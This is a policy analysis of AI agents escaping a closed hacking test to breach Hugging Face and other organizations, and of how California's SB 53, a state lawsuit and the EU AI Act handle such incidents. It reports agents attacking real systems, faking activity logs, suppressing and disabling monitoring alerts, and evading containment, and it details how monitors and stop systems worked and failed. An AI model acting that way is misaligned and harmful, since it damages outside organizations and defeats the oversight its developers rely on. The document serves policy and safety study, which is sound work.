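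The agents gained nothing from most of this. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents had already found the answer they needed but kept attacking for days because they believed that the grading software would also check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this. Some agents refused to join in. Another hesitated to attack a real company, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO".

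Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without help from OpenAI. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence, so it might well have traced the attack to OpenAI even if OpenAI had stayed silent. This makes OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 somewhat weaker evidence of openness than it first appeared.

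### Three categories that require harm

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to tell OES about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Arnold and Llerena (2026) apply the law's definition of such an incident to the breach in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI. The definition has four categories, and the laws of New York and Illinois repeat it word for word.

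The first category covers theft of a model's weights, or unauthorized access or changes to them, that results in death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents gained administrator control over part of the company's research network. But the breach injured nobody, so it falls outside this category whether or not the agents could have reached any weights.

The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. The breach came nowhere near the law's figures for casualties or damage.

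The third is loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. Again, nobody was hurt, so this category does not apply whether or not OpenAI lost control, which is open to dispute. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, in comments reported by Common Dreams, objected to calling the incident a loss of control because OpenAI had given the models both the task and the access they used. Most people would probably say that a company has lost control of software that breaks into another firm without its knowledge.

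### The fourth category

The last category covers a frontier model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls ..." even if no harm results. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.

The statute's exception for evaluations appears only in the fourth category and applies only to an evaluation designed to elicit the deceptive behavior itself. Suppose Halden tells a model that it will be shut down tomorrow, leaves the monitoring software within its reach, and watches whether the model disables the software and lies. Halden would not have to report a lie in that test, but the exception would not apply if the model did the same thing during a biology exam. Some press accounts made the exception sound much broader. KQED, for example, reported that the law "expressly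 excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running".

ExploitGym is more like the biology exam. It tests hacking inside a closed environment, and as far as Arnold and Llerena know, nobody designed it to provoke an attack on a real company, so they consider this element arguably satisfied. The agents first reached the internet in May, during training runs rather than evaluations, which makes the exception even harder to apply to the whole episode.

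Deception was the more doubtful element when Arnold and Llerena wrote in July. Nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide anything, and arguably they had just used every available means of passing the test. METR's report of August 26 later found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. Faking a log is much closer to what the statute describes than breaking through a barrier, although it would help to know whether the agents meant to mislead OpenAI's staff or only the software that graded them.

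The requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk somewhat, and that a breach with limited financial harm falls far short of mass casualties. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk specifically includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that escape their developer's control, and the breach was a small example of both. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" for the world. A lawyer could now make a respectable argument that the incident was reportable, but that argument could easily fail on this requirement.

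Arnold and Llerena argue more broadly that the definition is circular. A developer has a duty to report only after it has established that a model deceived it and how much danger the deception reveals, but a report should help answer those same questions.

### OES's decision

Jonathan Snow of OES told the Assembly hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. METR had not yet published its finding about the logs. An OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

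The spokesperson's reason justifies excluding some incidents. A state emergency agency has no particular need to know if a criminal tricks someone in Halden's payroll department into revealing a password. But a reporting rule could easily exclude that kind of theft and still cover the Hugging Face breach, because only the breach involved a model attacking outsiders on its own.

OpenAI proposed a change to SB 53 on August 21. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the change would require developers to watch for behavior that could get a model past another organization's security and expose that organization's confidential information. The Hugging Face breach would clearly qualify, and nobody would have to prove deception or estimate the risk of a catastrophe.

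The legislature seems to have expected few reports. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that it was "no secret" that when the law passed, no frontier company met its thresholds for an incident report. Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believed his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach.

Even a mandatory report would have contained little. Arnold and Llerena note that the state laws require not much more than the date and a brief summary. If OpenAI's 15 days began on July 20, when it connected the two investigations, OES would have received that summary by August 4. OpenAI's voluntary public post of July 21 already had more detail, and the August report, also voluntary, had far more.

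The rules also let OpenAI decide what to disclose. OpenAI's first post (2026) did not mention the warning signs of May and June. A spokesperson said the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED, so some officials may have known more than the public. But SB 53 gave California no power to demand what OpenAI left out. Arnold and Llerena propose giving agencies investigative powers and letting companies send a simple notice first and a full report once the emergency is over. They would also let companies combine less serious events in periodic reports, which would partly address OES's worry about volume.

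### How the other incidents became known

The volume might be large. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI found many of these cases only by reviewing old records.

In one of them, on June 18, an agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines got into an Australian government health portal. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI identified the intrusion on August 11 and told the Australian government on September 10, twelve weeks after it happened. In another case, agents hijacked a German website in May, and the public learned of it from Reuters rather than from OpenAI.

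Other developers had similar incidents, including Anthropic, which disclosed four between July 30 and September 9. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic had told its Claude models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly but found no attempt at concealment. If that is right, the fourth category would not cover these incidents, because the models did not deceive anyone.

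In July, KQED warned that silence from Google DeepMind and Meta did not mean they had no similar incidents to report. Meta disclosed one within days of OpenAI's disclosure, and CNN reported it in August under the title *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. In September, Google confirmed that its models had entered other companies' systems, as The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

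In all of these cases the public found out from the companies or the press. SB 53 didn't cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta either, according to Mission Local. The first disclosures probably made the later ones easier, since admitting to a breach looked less unusual in September than it would have in June. In September OpenAI also set itself a timetable for disclosing incidents. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, it allows six business days for a case that is ready to publish, twelve for one that needs a minor investigation, and longer for complex ones. The timetable is faster than SB 53's 15 days for simple cases and covers much more, but OpenAI can abandon it at any time.

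### A framework beside an unguarded test

OpenAI stated in its Frontier Governance Framework that models run in closed environments by default. Two days before it published the framework, agents in a training run had reached the internet. The staff drafting the framework may not have known, but another team at the company had noticed at about the same time. A written description of a safeguard is of little use if the people responsible for the safeguard don't learn that it has failed.

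OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework had a gap too. It committed OpenAI to safeguards during development, regardless of release plans, only for models that reached Critical, the highest risk level. Models rated High for cybersecurity needed safeguards before release or large-scale internal deployment. Only a small number of staff had access to the research model behind the breach, so it may not have triggered either requirement. In that case, the breach could have happened even if OpenAI fully followed its framework.

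OpenAI already had tools that would have helped. Automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning were watching many of its training runs and most internal use of its coding agents, but not this test. OpenAI also ran the test without the software and instructions it wraps around the public version of ChatGPT. It later found that these made models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym.

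When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its improved monitors, the monitors raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This was an easy test, because OpenAI had already studied the incident closely and used it to improve its monitoring. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and the June 27 alert had reached people who roughly understood what was happening and let it continue.

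### Two pauses and a second escape

OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs on July 19 and blocked the test the next day. By July 23, staff had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down, although OpenAI found and stopped one more version on July 29. On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold.

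OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It estimated that the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. If staff receive one of the most serious alerts and cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, they should pause the activity.

The new arrangements were tested on September 20, when a model in an exercise that was meant to be offline used a configuration error to contact an outside chatbot. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But an automatic stop failed, and staff took about two and a half hours to end the run by hand, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. Detection was much faster than in July, when agents had been on the internet for eleven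 days before the alert that exposed them. But if this counted as one of the most serious alerts, stopping the model took far longer than the standard OpenAI had announced a month earlier allowed.

Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI's upgrades had proved insufficient. The company again paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, and resumed training on October 1 without live internet access. During the pause, it had its own agents attack the few connections it had kept open for purposes such as logging. The agents found weaknesses in "almost every one of these services", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. It would have been better to run these tests before July, but this kind of testing finds flaws that a written plan can't reveal.

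In November it introduced Control Room, a central system that can cut off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that each job must get permission from the system before each model output. If Control Room fails, every job loses permission. The system should prevent a repeat of September's delay in carrying out a stop, but it would not have helped in June, when the on-call staff decided no stop was necessary.

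A research job that runs agents must now also have an approved safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called that standard an "aspirational north star" rather than something the company had achieved. The September run already had a safety case of some kind. It relied on the assumptions that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would catch any successful attempt. The first assumption was wrong, but because it had been written down, OpenAI could tell which part of its argument had failed. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

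These changes improve several signs an outsider might use to judge preparedness. OpenAI now uses substantial computing power for monitoring, notices incidents sooner, and has delayed valuable work because of risk. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the time the company's researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September. Most of the numbers come from OpenAI, which has a strong incentive to present its recovery favorably, but the pauses were expensive, and the September account includes failures the company could have left out.

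### Whether the law caused the changes

The breach itself best explains the first changes. OpenAI began stopping the tests on July 19, after the alert about its own network, and blocked them altogether on July 20, when it linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach. It told the public a day later. The European Commission could not use its enforcement powers over these models until August 2. SB 53 had been in force since January without leading to similar changes, and it doesn't require developers to keep their tests offline.

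OpenAI had also responded to similar trouble before. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on July 20, 2026, describes how the company paused staff access to another internal model after unexpected failures, then restored limited access with better monitoring.

The causes of the later changes are harder to separate. OpenAI announced the training pause sixteen days after the EU's powers began, and the Commission was among those asking questions. Hugging Face's chief executive had called on August 3 for a duty to disclose such attacks, and more than 1,100 people working in AI had asked Washington for a way to slow the race. California's attorney general opened an investigation and later sued. A company in this position has good reason to fix its safeguards thoroughly and to say so publicly. European enforcement may have affected how much OpenAI documented or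 how quickly it finished, but in its August post OpenAI gave only two reasons for the slowdown, the breach and the abilities of its next model, Astra.

Astra is the best evidence here that a safety framework can change what a company does. On August 7 OpenAI determined that the model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It then extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools and required its strictest security for work on the model. Its Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards during development at that level, so this preset threshold probably contributed to the decision. But OpenAI had adopted the framework voluntarily, before any of the laws applied, and the breach had just shown the company why such safeguards mattered.

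Politics played a clearer part in OpenAI's decision to let in outside assessors. In the autumn the company gave four organizations access to its internal models and systems. It wrote that this would "also support" its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it had agreed to independent assessments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* treats this as an admission that political pressure forced the decision, which overstates what the company wrote. The accord is a voluntary agreement with the federal government, so the decision is also poor evidence for the effect of a mandatory framework.

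A law might matter more for companies that have not had such a public shock. A Google DeepMind employee told Business Insider, in an interview quoted by The Next Web, that only the leading companies were in a position to slow down, and asked, "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?" SB 53 sets no minimum for safeguards, so it does not force xAI to learn from OpenAI's experience.

It doesn't necessarily hold OpenAI to the new measures either. The company intends to keep frontier training offline until it decides for itself that its other safeguards are adequate. If it wrote the measures into its Frontier Governance Framework, California could penalize it for ignoring them. But in August, OpenAI promised to add them to the Preparedness Framework, which it treats as separate from its legal obligations.

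## California's investigation and lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face breach and a series of other incidents. SB 53 had not required OpenAI to report the breach, so the state used general powers that long predate laws about frontier AI. The state obtained an important number from the company using those powers, but only after the breach was public.

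### An investigation with limits

OpenAI had already given access to two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, which published their findings in late August. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited them to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem.

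Those dates cover the attack and the June 27 alert that exposed the agents' message board. They leave out May, when agents first reached the internet and an OpenAI team noticed, and the week in July when OpenAI worked out that the attackers were its own agents. Even for those 18 days, the researchers could describe what the agents did but had agreed not to judge whether staff should have stopped the test.

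No law required OpenAI to give outside researchers access, and the researchers presumably had to accept its conditions to get it. They produced the best public evidence about the agents' behavior, including the faked activity logs, but they gave up the questions that matter most for preparedness. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that the report was good but contained little about OpenAI's "organizational failures".

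### More than 80 losses of control

Bonta announced a formal investigation in early September. His office served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30 and announced it the next day (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), so some newspapers date it to September and others to October. The subpoena was part of a broader inquiry into security incidents at OpenAI, so it had none of the date limits that METR and Redwood had accepted.

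The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the lawsuit, accuses OpenAI of stonewalling. It describes the company's answers to the state as "just a smattering" of public information and blog posts, plus redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected incidents.

OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly reported 27 such incidents when Attorney General Bonta sued, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The state therefore learned of at least 50 incidents that OpenAI had not made public.

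Bonta called the breach "only one of 80 known incidents", but the others may not be similar, because an agent that got onto the internet without permission and read a public web page might also count as a loss of control. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI itself reported these cases and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the breach. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Detrow and Myrow, 2026) reports that the state disagrees, citing an Australian government health portal that an agent entered in June.

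The complaint also cites incidents involving the Wikimedia Foundation and RubyGems, a repository of shared software code. In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau websites, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

The order of events in July is unclear. The state writes that OpenAI claims to have discovered its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. According to OpenAI's published account, an alert on its own network led it to the agents, and it then told Hugging Face. The difference matters for judging preparedness because a company that detects its own loss of control is better prepared than one that learns of it from the victim.

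### Unfair competition and public nuisance

Neither of the state's two claims depends on a law about AI. One is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI allowed its agents to enter other organizations' systems without permission.

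The other claim is public nuisance, which under California law is a harm that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people, such as a factory covering a neighborhood in smoke. The state argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone with a computer connected to the internet, and that this danger outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. This claim seems harder to win because, unlike the factory's smoke, much of the harm that worries the state, such as an attack on a hospital or a power grid, hasn't happened.

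The state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If it instead found that OpenAI had misled a million customers and counted each customer as a separate violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant.

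The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), it is seeking a court order that would force OpenAI to put in place monitoring systems and secure testing environments. OpenAI has already introduced versions of both, but without an order it can relax them whenever it likes. The state has some reason to want one, since another agent escaped in September after OpenAI had strengthened its security.

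### Why the state did not use SB 53

The state has not made a separate claim under SB 53. The complaint's cover cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, and its introduction doesn't mention SB 53. The state seeks a penalty under the Unfair Competition Law. That law's ban on unlawful practices lets the state rely on violations of other laws, so SB 53 could still come up in the case.

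The most likely explanation is that SB 53 fits the facts badly. OpenAI may not have violated its own framework by running the test. SB 53's ban on false statements is narrower than the Unfair Competition Law, which covers misleading claims about any part of a company's testing. SB 53 also punishes violations with a fine, but the state mainly wants a judge to order safer testing.

SB 53 therefore seems to have a narrow reach. It was written for AI disasters, but the state's first major lawsuit over escaped AI agents rests on laws that also apply to businesses outside AI. Still, prosecutors often choose the claim that is easiest to prove, so Bonta's choice of claims does not establish that OpenAI complied with SB 53.

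SB 53 may also have helped the state indirectly. A deception claim needs a public statement to compare with the facts, and SB 53 requires developers to publish such statements. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for example, describes closed testing environments with restricted connections. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is close to the main offense under SB 53, and uses this to support the claim that OpenAI's assurances were misleading. However, OpenAI had published safety assurances for years before the law, so the state might have had enough material anyway.

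A later discovery is closer to what SB 53 covers. In October OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the complaint as described in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026). SB 53 can require a developer to report a model that deceives it to get around its monitoring, and the exception for evaluations wouldn't apply to everyday internal use. OpenAI may have reported this to OES, but the public can't check because such reports are confidential.

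### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI denies that it obstructed the investigation and says it has briefed Bonta's office several times. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the state seemed to be singling out the company for a problem that all the major AI labs have found. Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed reports, including independent ones, and strengthened its safeguards since the breach.

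The complaint about being singled out has some merit, because Anthropic, Google and Meta have all confirmed that their models entered other organizations' systems. But OpenAI's breach was the first to become public and is the best documented, so it was a natural place to start. Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. OpenAI's higher count of incidents is only weak evidence that it is more careless than its rivals, since it may have searched its old records more thoroughly or defined incidents more broadly.

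No court has ruled on any of this. Daniel Ho, a professor of technology law at Stanford, told Detrow and Myrow that the lawsuit could produce a fuller account of what happened through discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. Discovery could cover the questions that METR and Redwood agreed not to examine, such as who knew about the escapes in May and why the tests continued. If OpenAI and the state settle before trial, the public may never see the answers.

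### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

Before Bonta announced his investigation, OpenAI had asked California to regulate it more strictly. In a LinkedIn post on August 21, its global affairs team proposed that SB 53 require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier.

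In that earlier campaign, OpenAI (2025) urged Newsom to avoid state rules that duplicated or conflicted with those of similar democracies. The company had just announced that it would sign the EU's Code of Practice, which it said already created similar requirements. It also warned that heavy compliance costs would hurt small companies.

Its critics now use the same argument against it. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which makes tools for controlling AI systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules could create a "moat" around established companies. OpenAI has already paid for its new safeguards, which by its own account caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." Requiring the same safeguards of everyone would cost OpenAI little and force its rivals to catch up. Kimura added that the safeguards might be necessary anyway.

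How much the rule would hurt small companies depends on whom it covered. If the monitoring duty had the same $500 million revenue limit as SB 53's heaviest duties, it would spare startups. Companies just above the limit would have less work to monitor than larger developers, so they would spend less on computing power. But engineers and review committees are closer to a fixed cost, which would weigh more on a company with $600 million in revenue than on one with $60 billion.

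The objection about competition therefore seems to be a good reason to keep the revenue limit but a weak reason to reject monitoring, because a small company's agents can also break into a hospital.

According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), METR has testified to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they are testing, or on written instructions to restrain them. If a law required only monitoring, a developer could comply by using a monitor that its agents can turn off. To improve preparedness, the law would also need to require some test of whether the monitoring works. Regulators would see more only if it also made companies report what they find.

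### What officials have proposed since

Several politicians who shaped the existing laws want to go further than OpenAI does. On September 3, Scott Wiener and Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote that state's AI safety bill, joined other lawmakers in calling for frontier companies to slow down. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a complete pause, but Wiener, who is running for Congress with financial support from employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, did not go that far.

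Others would prefer federal action. Representatives Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, who had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, told Mission Local they did not regret doing so. Khanna wants a federal AI Safety Institute that would regulate reinforcement learning. In September, Bonta and a bipartisan group of attorneys general asked Congress to regulate large AI models immediately.

Newsom signed an executive order that calls for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents. SB 1047 would have required developers to maintain a kill switch. He recommended much stricter state rules two days after the lawsuit. Most of these proposals are still requests or recommendations, and none would give Bonta new evidence for his case.

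### Whether general powers are enough

The lawsuit gives opponents of AI-specific laws a decent argument. Bonta's office had no AI-specific power to demand information, yet it obtained an incident count three times the public one. General laws can also reach companies of any size and types of accident that no legislator foresaw, and other governments are using them too. The Federal Trade Commission is conducting an industry-wide inquiry, and Iowa's attorney general leads a group of 15 states seeking information from OpenAI, according to Singh's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*.

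However, the subpoena came about 18 weeks after an OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access in late May. Bonta opened the formal investigation only after OpenAI had disclosed its role in the breach. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion and OpenAI had kept quiet, the attorney general would have had little reason to ask about it. Bores made a similar point to Mission Local, saying that national security depends on planning a response before an attack.

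Bonta also had an advantage he would lack with most other developers, because OpenAI signed a binding agreement with security commitments when he approved its corporate restructuring in 2025. The commitments included an internal committee to review each model's safety. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes Politico's reporting, quotes him as saying that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". Even so, he complained in November that OpenAI had not answered his detailed questions.

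A subpoena works best when the state already knows roughly what to ask for, which it could learn from incident reports. SB 53 was supposed to provide such reports, but the best-known incident of the year did not meet its reporting threshold. A lower threshold would have given California a reason to start asking questions in the summer, and the state could then have used its general powers to obtain what a brief report left out.

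Relying on lawsuits may also make companies less candid. OpenAI told the state about the 80 losses of control, and the state put the figure in the introduction to its complaint. Another developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude it is safer not to search old records too carefully. A clear duty to look for and report incidents would make that riskier, though the duty would work better if companies that reported promptly could expect more lenient treatment.

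## The EU AI Act and the Commission's requests for information

The EU's AI Office can question frontier developers without a subpoena, and developers must tell it about their most powerful models while they are still building them. Since August 2, 2026, it has also been able to demand documents, test models itself and have a model taken off the European market. The law lets it see far more than California's OES can, but in its first four months with these powers, it has only asked questions.

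### Duties that begin during development

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". A model falls into this category by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* also lists harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, two dangers that California's law leaves out.

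A provider of such a model must test it, including with deliberate attacks, and assess and reduce the risks. It must also protect the model and its hardware from hackers, and record and report serious incidents. Companies that release their models openly are not exempt from these duties, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

The provider must also notify the Commission once it knows that it is developing a model of this kind. SB 53 does not require developers to announce that they are training such a model, though OES might learn about an unreleased one from a developer's summary of internal risks.

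### How the Code of Practice fills in the duties

Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice, and the EU published it on July 10, 2025. Two of its chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, applies only to providers whose models pose systemic risk.

Under that chapter, a company must write a safety framework with measurable risk tiers, including at least one that its models have not yet reached. It must also forecast when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the company must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release, then give the AI Office a complete, unredacted copy within five business days.

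Suppose Halden notifies the Commission on March 1 that it is training a model above the threshold, which it plans to release in September. It must confirm its framework by March 29, and the AI Office should have the full text about a week later. Halden must also run quick tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as whenever training has used a certain amount of computing power. The AI Office would therefore know about the model roughly six months before release, and could ask about the tests while Halden still had time to make changes.

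Before the release, Halden must submit a Model Report. The report covers the risks Halden identified, how it analyzed them, what safeguards it added, how the model behaves and what outside evaluators found. It resembles a system card, but its main reader is the regulator, so Halden has less reason to leave out details that would help an attacker.

After release, Halden must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable versions, including some with few safety restrictions, unless a similarly safe model is already available to them. It may not retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith and follow its disclosure rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. None of the voluntary frameworks that SaferAI graded had promised evaluators that kind of independence.

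The Code also turns the Act's duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay" into fixed deadlines. Each starts when the company learns that its model was involved.

| Result of the incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
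| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The second row has no equivalent in the Californian law. Companies must also update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident.

### Signing and refusing

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it.

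A company that refuses to sign the Code must still obey the AI Act and find its own way to show that it does. A signatory can argue that it followed the Code's measures, but Meta must first persuade the AI Office that its own methods are adequate, so it can probably expect more questions. Refusing also brought a smaller disadvantage in the first year. In guidelines quoted by EUbusiness, the Commission promised that the AI Office would work closely with providers to help them comply, "in particular" those that adhered to the Code.

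Even after signing, a company has until August 2, 2027 to bring any model it released before August 2, 2025 into compliance with the rules.

### A year without the power to fine

In the year before it could enforce the duties, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which providers sent it information and discussed how to improve their risk assessments and safeguards. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, describes the supervision in this period as very cooperative. Mätzler's firm represents AI providers in Europe and saw the supervision from their side.

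The European Commission still calls these dialogues its "first tool of choice" because, it says, they let the AI Office assess compliance and help providers comply by clearing up questions. It planned to continue and perhaps intensify them after August 2, and to use its formal powers where dialogue was not enough.

Starting with informal talks is sensible because nobody has settled how to measure whether a model might escape its developer's control. An engineer at Halden may be able to teach the AI Office more in an afternoon than the company's lawyers would in a 40-page reply. But a regulator that cannot compel cooperation depends on each company's goodwill. In May 2026, after models with strong hacking abilities had appeared, the Commission was still negotiating for access to them. KFGO reported that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said OpenAI had offered access, while talks with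 Anthropic had not reached that stage. The Decoder reported that the Commission had not yet decided which of its bodies would get the access OpenAI had offered.

### The first formal requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks of gaining its new powers, on August 24 according to Mätzler. A law firm's article on Mondaq gives the date as August 29, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported the requests on August 26. The firm may have mistaken the date of the announcement for the date of sending, since Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, posted about the requests on LinkedIn over the weekend of August 29–30.

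More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Regnier told reporters on September 1 that the requests covered copyright and the safety and security of models, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties.

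The requests were probably less about severe risk than the figure of 30 suggests. According to the Mondaq article, the copyright requests alone went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in the dialogues. Separate requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release went to developers of some of the most advanced models. If that account is right, many providers had still not taken part after a year of voluntary dialogue.

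The AI Office titled the letters "Simple request for information". For general-purpose models, the Act's maximum fine also applies to ignoring a request or giving a false or incomplete answer. The risk of a fine makes the answers more credible than a blog post, although the AI Office must still be able to recognize false answers.

The Commission did not name the recipients. According to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*, it gave as its reason that these were simple requests and that dialogue continued with all the companies. Regnier would not confirm whether OpenAI and Anthropic were on the list. By October the Commission was reviewing the replies, but it has not published any of them.

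### What OpenAI reported

On July 31, two days before the AI Office's powers began, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission of their incidents before the public knew (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). If the officials were right, Brando Benifei was wrong to complain that the EU learned of the Hugging Face breach from a blog post.

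OpenAI announced its role in the breach the day after it linked its agents to it, so the Commission probably had only about a day's notice. There is no sign that OpenAI had told the Commission about its agents' escapes in May, when a warning might still have prevented the breach.

OpenAI also filed an incident report about Hugging Face under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. It is unclear whether the report arrived before the public announcement, because the officials' phrase "informed by the two providers" could refer to a phone call rather than the report.

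Press accounts of a second report seem to rest on a misunderstanding. In early September, four security researchers revealed that thousands of OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki as a message board between May 11 and July 2. When reporters asked about it on September 7, Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when it arrived, according to EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*. Several outlets took this report to be about the wiki, and Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, discussed why the company would report something so minor. But Euractiv wrote on September 18 that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. As quoted, Regnier did not say which incident he meant, and he was most likely referring to the Hugging Face incident.

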